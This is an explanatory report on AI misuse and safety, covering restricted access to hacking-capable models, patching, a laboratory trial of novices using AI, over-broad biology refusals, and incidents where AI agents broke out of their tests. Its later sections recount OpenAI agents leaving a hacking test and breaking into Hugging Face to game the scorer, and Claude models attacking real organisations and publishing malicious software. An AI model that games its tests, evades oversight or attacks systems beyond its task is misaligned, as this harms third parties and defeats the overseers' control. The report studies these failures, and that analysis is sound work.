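Developers can also keep the strongest hacking abilities away from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a group of mostly large US firms and withheld it from the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let these firms find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had similar tools.

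Mosk found that the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese firms, which had no access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws attackers exploited did not measurably change. A smaller share of the disclosed flaws was exploited, but only because the total had grown. Mosk calls the evidence on attacks suggestive, and his counts of exploited flaws are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in that number.

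The restriction also had drawbacks. Independent researchers, who are paid to find flaws in other companies' software, could not use Mythos. Firms in China and Russia could not use it either, although people elsewhere use their products. The restriction may have kept Mythos from the attackers in Anthropic's September report, but it would not have stopped them, because their cyber operations all used weaker models and evidently still did a lot of damage.

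Restricting access to a model offers protection only until attackers can download a comparable one. In 2026, Mythos Preview still had a wide lead. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Mosk reports that Chinese models, several of which anyone can download, also lagged behind Mythos.

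A gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months of protection remain. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is a rough guide but isn't specific to hacking or to downloadable models. If the estimate holds for both, by about September 2026 attackers could download a model as capable as the one GTG-1002 used, and by about April 2027 one comparable to Mythos Preview.

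The head start is useful only if defenders fix enough flaws before it ends. Those fixes remain useful afterwards, whatever attackers can download.

### Patching faster

An installed patch closes a flaw to attackers whether they work by hand, use a hosted model or run a downloaded one.

In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. A flaw is in the most urgent category if the affected device is exposed to the internet, an attack can be automated and would give total control of the device, and attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix such a flaw, CyberScoop reports, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, since a patch does not remove an intruder.

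A three-day deadline is ambitious by current standards. Paubox, a security vendor, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days. The directive may still be workable because the urgent category is small. At one large agency, that category covered 1% of flaws, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

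Giving vendors better tools adds to the backlog. By June 2026, the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a "patch wave" and has told organisations to prepare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Attackers also learn about a flaw from every disclosure, so a faster vendor can leave a customer who is slow to install fixes worse off. Mosk could observe when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them.

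Patching also can't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw nobody else knows about or logs in with a stolen password. In Mandiant's investigations, exploited flaws accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025. Even if every organisation had installed every patch immediately, attackers could still have used the methods behind the other 68%.

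## Novices with AI help in a biology laboratory

A chatbot can answer hard questions about virology, but those answers only become dangerous if a person can apply them in a laboratory. Someone who wants to spread a dangerous virus first has to make it, which takes equipment, practical skill and weeks of work, whereas a hacker can try out an attack on a computer in seconds.

Uplift measures how much of an AI system's capability people can use. It compares how well they do a task with AI help against how well they do it with the next best resource, usually the internet. If 10% of people succeed with AI and 5% with the internet alone, the uplift is twofold.

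*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory test of uplift so far, a randomised trial. Because AI access was assigned at random, researchers could actually run the counterfactual test, which is rarely possible.

### The trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The trial tested the models with the developers' filters against dangerous biology turned off.

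Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but nobody told them how to achieve those goals. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks represented skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence of tasks. The virus involved was relatively safe and cannot replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

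| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core sequence, and five did so without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

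### What nine successes can show

There were so few successes that chance could easily have changed the result. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The AI group did slightly worse, with an uplift of 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

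The researchers had planned for far more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which would raise a 10% chance to 14%. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main comparison but deserves less weight, because they had not planned it in advance.

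Success was also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both the DNA and virus tasks had completed the core sequence. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed both. The actual figures were roughly two and three times as high, respectively. This is partly because dropouts counted as failures, but some participants were probably also much better at laboratory work than others.

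The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Many respondents evidently underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

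### Why high test scores did not carry over

Participants in the trial could use models that had done very well on written tests, including OpenAI's o3. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Novices seem unable to use much of that ability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the same kind of test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55–61%. Some of the gap may be because the novices used older models. But novices also often can't tell which answer to trust or what to ask next, and 40% of the trial's AI group never showed the model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which is plausible for skills that people learn by watching.

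Poor manual skill is only part of the explanation, because the models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at the planning for the DNA task, which participants did on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

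That changes the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. If good advice had given a workable plan to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been the better laboratory workers. Still, it suggests that better models could help novices considerably even without improving their manual skills.

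Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. The trial therefore can't replace a test of 2026 models. But the trial's forecasters expected only 7% of participants with AI help to complete the core sequence if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

Nobody seems to have published such a repeat by November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which appeared that month, tests how well AI agents interpret raw laboratory data and involves no novices doing lab work. Computer tests are much quicker to run than laboratory trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, but even then the results would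 apply to models that developers had already replaced.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices attempted a set of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### Novices and experts

Anthropic's 2026 judgements sound much more worrying than the trial's results. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

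In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

These findings are compatible with the trial because they concern newer models and mostly more skilled people. They also rest on different evidence, since developers have relied heavily on written tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model documentation it reviewed. The trial is a good reason to be careful about what such scores imply for novices.

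The lower threshold is also partly a precaution. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, which is weaker than showing that they do. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

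Experts may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. They can also carry out a good plan once they have it. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is right and the laboratory work goes well:

chance of success = (chance of a good plan) × (chance of carrying it out).

If a novice has a 20% chance of making a good plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, the novice's overall chance of success is 1%. If the expert's chances are 50% and 60%, the expert's overall chance is 30%. If AI then raises both people's chance of making a good plan to 80%, the novice's overall chance rises to 4% and the expert's to 48%. The novice's chance has grown fourfold and the expert's only 1.6-fold, but the expert has gained 18 percentage points and the novice three.

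Whether AI adds more danger by helping novices or by helping experts depends on how many people in each group would try to cause an epidemic. There are far more novices than experts, but very few people in either group want to cause one. A state programme or a well-funded group can also hire experts, so a model that makes experts more productive could matter more than one that helps a lone beginner.

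The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes cases consistent with this. The biology users who worried Anthropic most in its September 2026 misuse report were scientists. One was preparing a grant application for work that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible, and there were signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic could not always tell whether such research was meant for weapons or medicine. It also said that older models such as Claude Opus 4, which the trial's participants used, had been too weak to help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models.

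Running the trial with experts would be harder, because they are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

### Faster answers, same eight weeks

Faster models would have changed very little in the trial. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If each answer took 30 seconds, they spent less than 12 minutes of a four-hour session waiting for the model, so instant answers would have saved them under 5% of their time. Faster answers also would not have sped up cell growth or helped participants learn to pipette more quickly.

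AI did save time on one task, growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. Better advice saved this time by helping people avoid some failed attempts, so a model that gave the same advice ten times faster would have saved hardly any more.

The same pattern appears with current models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tested how well AI agents could use real laboratory records to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met about 41% of the marking criteria, but Astra took five minutes per task and Opus took 35. If the chosen experiment takes a week, the half hour saved is about 0.3% of the total time, whereas a wrong choice wastes the whole week.

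Besides waiting, the difficulty of testing ideas limits speed in biology. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a proposed answer in mathematics at almost no cost, while a biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A fast model can generate a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out which ones work.

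Robots can save some laboratory time by running many experiments side by side. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments to make a protein more cheaply, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. People chose the goal and set the limits. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the six rounds of experiments still took six months. Robots of this kind could eventually matter more for novices than a faster chatbot, because they do the physical work.

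### Refusing to help

If the danger comes from capability reaching the wrong person, the developer's most direct remedy is to withhold it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026, it sent many biology and chemistry questions to an older model, according to HLTH (2026).

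One objection to blocking biology questions is that most people who ask about viruses are students, doctors and researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the range of blocked biology questions was "sometimes comically" broad. Blocking legitimate questions is hard to avoid when malicious ones are rare. In a hypothetical case where a model received a million biology questions a day, ten of them malicious, a filter that caught nine of those and wrongly stopped 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 legitimate questions a day.

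In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In the invented example, a cut that size would still leave 1,500 legitimate questions blocked each day. The remaining blocks affect people in the fields that develop vaccines and antidotes.

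Developers could exempt researchers whose identity they have checked. That would help most legitimate users, but a qualification is weak evidence of intent, and the worrying users in Anthropic's September report were scientists. Checking the purpose of the work and the institution behind it would catch more such users, but would require more paperwork and reduce privacy.

A filter also gives no protection while it is off, and Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Filters, like account bans, don't affect downloaded copies of a model.

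### Screening DNA and preparing for outbreaks

Other remedies act on the physical steps, so they work whichever model someone used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order matches, staff can ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA before shipping it. The trial did not test this obstacle, because Active Site gave participants all the materials they needed.

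Screening places little burden on ordinary customers, since most orders match nothing dangerous. But its effectiveness depends on how many suppliers screen and on constant updates to their databases. A supplier that does not screen undercuts those that do. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework's replacement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median expert on a test of evading such screening, so greater capability also threatens this safeguard.

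Screening may do more against novices than against experts, who can make more of what they need themselves. Public health measures such as early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production reduce the harm from an attack whatever the attacker's skill, and from laboratory accidents and natural epidemics. They burden researchers very little, but they cost governments a lot of money and bring no visible benefit in a year without an outbreak.

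The slowness of biology also gives police and suppliers weeks or months to notice a dangerous project. But once a virus is spreading, it delays a new vaccine, because cells have to grow and trials have to finish.

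## The intrusion into Hugging Face that nobody ordered

In the biology trial, people set the goals and AI systems helped them. In July 2026, without anyone asking them to, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents left their test environment to try to get a passing score.

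OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had written and done.

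### What the agents did

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and meant to work alone. On 8 July some of them reached the internet and began leaving messages for one another, though OpenAI had intended neither. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

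The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login details, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

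The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that other methods would not count. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the text without using the flaw. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the text. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

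OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the break-in didn't even help them cheat.

Words such as "concluded" here refer to what the agents wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces while it works. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar complains that more colourful accounts treat the agents too much like people, and prefers the dry style of a crash investigation. He has a point, but the written reasoning is still useful evidence. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few declined to join, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

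That makes the incident easier to classify than the PocketOS deletion. Under the Google DeepMind scheme, the intrusion counts as misalignment because the agents knowingly acted against their developer's intent.

### Flaws that nobody had found

The agents found and exploited several flaws that the software's makers did not know about. OpenAI had tested the environment before using it, but testers can only check for weaknesses they think of.

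An earlier failure shows how much capability matters. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time trying to get around the restriction, and only its inability to do so prevented a breach. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because the later agents also had information that others had shared.

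Some steps required much less skill. Several of the logins the agents used were already exposed on the internet, so a weaker system might also have found them, though it probably would not have got as far with them.

Capability also can't explain why some agents joined more readily than others. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. Sol accounted for about 10% of the agents in the investigators' main set of message-board records but only about 5% of the attackers, so Sol agents seem to have joined less often. They may have had smaller budgets or started at a different time, but OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and work with other agents, which probably made it more likely to join.

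### Training, persistence and settings

OpenAI found that the prototype had learned bad behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Some agents earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or tampering with systems they were not meant to touch. OpenAI's review found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. OpenAI did not intend this, but the propensity came partly from its choices as the developer.

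Agents were also more likely to probe their surroundings and find the messages the longer they were allowed to reason. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, larger token budgets helped models solve more tasks. In this case they also gave agents more time to give up on the permitted methods and try others.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. It compared its bare research setup with the settings its customers get, which include a system prompt (standing instructions that come before any task) and the software around the model. With the customer settings, this rate could fall more than 100-fold. Neither the prompt nor the software makes the model less capable, so the drop appears to come entirely from a change in propensity.

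The figure may not be typical, since "could fall" describes only what is possible. One passage of the report calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI also doesn't say which model it tested. It had stopped all use of the prototype and restricted access to it by 25 July, so the comparison may well have involved a different model.

Even a 100-fold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs many agents. Suppose one agent in 20 would try to compromise an outside system, and better settings reduce that to one in 2,000. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attempts falls from 1,000 to ten. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is still above 99.99%. But ten agents are much less likely than 1,000 to find each other and draw in hundreds more, so the harm could fall more than 100-fold.

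### Discoveries shared among hundreds of agents

The formula for repeated attempts assumed that each attempt was independent, but these agents told each other what worked. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Another repeated it and posted the result, and hundreds switched to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined.

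Sharing raised each later attempt's chance of success, because an agent that could not have found the first weakness could still use it.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. A lone agent would have learned nothing from them, but in a group the other agents could see the result. The investigators admit this is hard to confirm without further tests, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait.

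*Safety's Second Way* argues that groups of agents are a separate route to catastrophe, and that safety researchers have neglected known precautions such as monitoring for collusion. The incident supports at least part of this, because some agents cited the behaviour of others as a reason to continue, which testing one agent at a time would not reveal.

Speed helped the attacking agents once they were inside. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. At a tenth of the speed, that would have taken more than five days. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after the first break-in, so it might have stopped slower agents before they gained that access.

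However, companies often notice an intruder because of what the intruder does. Slower agents would have done less in those two days, so Hugging Face might have taken longer to notice them. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents might also have come later. Slowing the agents would have helped most with warnings that staff had already received, because staff would have had more time to work out what the warnings meant.

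### Four warnings

OpenAI had several such warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face, and one more afterwards.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not be stopped |
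| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The advice of 27 June looks like the worst mistake, since staff already knew that agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. But stopping the test that day might not have prevented the attack, because when OpenAI did stop and make repairs in early July, the agents found new flaws within days. An early stop would have worked only if OpenAI had also asked why the agents kept trying to get out.

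OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the new rule would have required a pause if the monitoring system had rated it severe enough.

The tasks were another operator problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. The test's creators had not intended to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% can't be done in the required way. That is higher than 22%, perhaps because models sometimes got the right answer in another way.

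Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented most of the trouble in July. But customers also ask for impossible things without realising it, as OpenAI did with the spreadsheet, so an agent needs to be able to report that it can't do the task and stop.

OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards on purpose, because a filter that blocks hacking would defeat a test of how well a model can hack. That is a good reason to turn off the filter, but it doesn't explain why nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning, since a monitor can raise an alarm without stopping a model from attempting its task. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring after the incident, so the monitors it had in July might not have done as well.

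### Alignment, security and the limits on investigators

OpenAI blames misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards in its internal tests and a weak response to early warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises this as a failure of alignment as much as of security, but Haldar calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

The counterfactual test supports OpenAI's broader diagnosis. A properly sealed environment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whatever they were inclined to do, and agents that stopped at the limits of their task would have stayed inside even a poorly sealed one. Either change alone would have prevented the intrusion, so both failures were necessary for it to happen, as at PocketOS.

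OpenAI is less convincing when it calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which it lists as impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In May, agents had already faced impossible tasks, searched persistently for a way around them and left messages for one another. The July incident differed mostly in its scale and the damage it caused.

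The outside investigators covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI set, and seven questions that the two sides agreed on. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning.

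A commenter in an online discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticises OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport accident agency has, and wants a law requiring it after serious incidents if companies don't agree voluntarily. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should look for causes in training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

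Wijk and colleagues are more positive about the arrangement. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise, and that it supplied more data when they asked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about the report.

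There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it misled them.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

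These limits affect some claims more than others. The investigators saw what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, either directly or at least through their AI assistant. The claims about the causes in training, the value of better monitoring and the 100-fold difference rest only on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the 100-fold figure, because it makes the products OpenAI sells look much safer than the agents it tested.

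### The argument that capability is the root danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that operators and settings are distractions from a deeper problem. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how developers make modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing goals into it, and they can't reliably tell what goals it has learned. Training it to succeed at long, difficult tasks favours persistence and working around obstacles, so the model behaves as if it wants things. Its goals may resemble the developers' intentions only under the conditions of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution,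 which gave people a taste for sugar because it signalled energy, and people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.

A weak system with slightly wrong goals is a nuisance, but its developers can correct it. A superintelligence with wrong goals would have reasons to prevent correction and to take resources that people need. It would win any conflict because it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and inventing technology. On this view, it doesn't matter much how careful the builder is or how fast the system runs. The authors conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they want an international agreement to prevent it.

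Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that capability is the root danger also depends on a claim about what AI systems tend to do. A superintelligence that reliably did what people intended would not cause the catastrophe they predict. They claim that current training produces dangerous goals by default and that greater capability makes those goals fatal. Someone who rejects their conclusion has to dispute the claim about goals or expect people to keep control anyway.

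Soares saw the Hugging Face incident as a possible turning point. In an interview in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, he called it "GPT's first felony" because the models had, on their own initiative, done something that courts would punish a person for. He said that nobody had yet worked out how to make AI care about humanity. He thinks this is an engineering problem that can be solved, but that solving it needs more time than companies racing one another will allow.

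Much of the incident fits his reading. OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent, and it persisted in ways OpenAI did not want. The agents also collected access they did not immediately need. An AI classifier found that 66 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time had a general interest in gaining infrastructure or login details, though the investigators did not check those classifications closely. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to gather resources because they might be useful later.

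Other details fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less well. The agents wanted a passing score, and the records show no plan beyond that. They often tried to avoid automatic checks but rarely showed interest in hiding from people. When one agent suggested e-mailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person into helping), and the first agent dropped the idea. So the agents had learned some ethical limits, though they applied them very unevenly. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a few scattered limits are no protection against a system far better at finding ways around them.

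### Whether better settings would hold

The same model can be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it is given different instructions and software. This is the best evidence that capability is not the whole problem. A capable model need not be dangerous, and the people who choose its instructions and software have a lot of control over the risk.

This reply would be stronger if OpenAI had named the model and let someone else repeat the comparison. The agents in July also paid close attention to how a scorer might judge them. A model that behaves well in such a comparison could be responding to signs that it is being tested, and might behave worse in ordinary use. Nothing published shows that this happened, but a single test by the developer can't rule it out.

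Critics also doubt that the protection would last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger thezvi agrees and says developers need to fix the training that produces this behaviour but don't know how.

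These doubts are reasonable for barriers such as a sealed environment, because a model that is better at hacking is more likely to find a way out. They apply less clearly to a system prompt, which affects what the model tries to do. A more capable model might follow the prompt better because it understands what its operator means, but it might also find more ways to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. Training will influence which of these happens, so thezvi is probably right to put more weight on training than on barriers.

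Developers could test this by measuring each new model with and without the customer settings and publishing both results. A gap that stayed at 100-fold or grew as models improved would be good evidence that settings can keep up with capability. If the gap shrank with each generation, the critics would be right to worry. OpenAI has published one such comparison, which isn't enough to show a trend.

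Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept even a long series of good results as proof of safety, because each result would come from a system that people could still switch off, as OpenAI did with its prototype. They think that the first system able to win a conflict with people would create a new situation, and that if its goals were wrong, nobody would get a second try.

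## Safety tests left connected to real systems

OpenAI's agents had to find unknown software flaws before they could reach Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. It found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. A setup mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models had not needed to escape.

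Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to break-ins, four at the same organisation. In all six, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player must break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the text. The internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the security firm Irregular, its partner for these tests.

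Anthropic has since counted a fourth incident, involving the same partner, the same false statement about the internet and the same kind of setup error. A much larger search found no others as serious.

Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have brought Claude near a real system, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real company when it gets the chance.

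### What the models had reason to know

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke in, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later in the same post, Anthropic gives this as the reason in every run where a model recognised a real system and kept going, but the details it provides show this in only two of these four runs.

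Before Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrote that the internet must be fake, partly because the date was 2026. A model's training data ends before its release, so the real date can look wrong to it. To publish the package, it had to open a real e-mail account, and it tried to find money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

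The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

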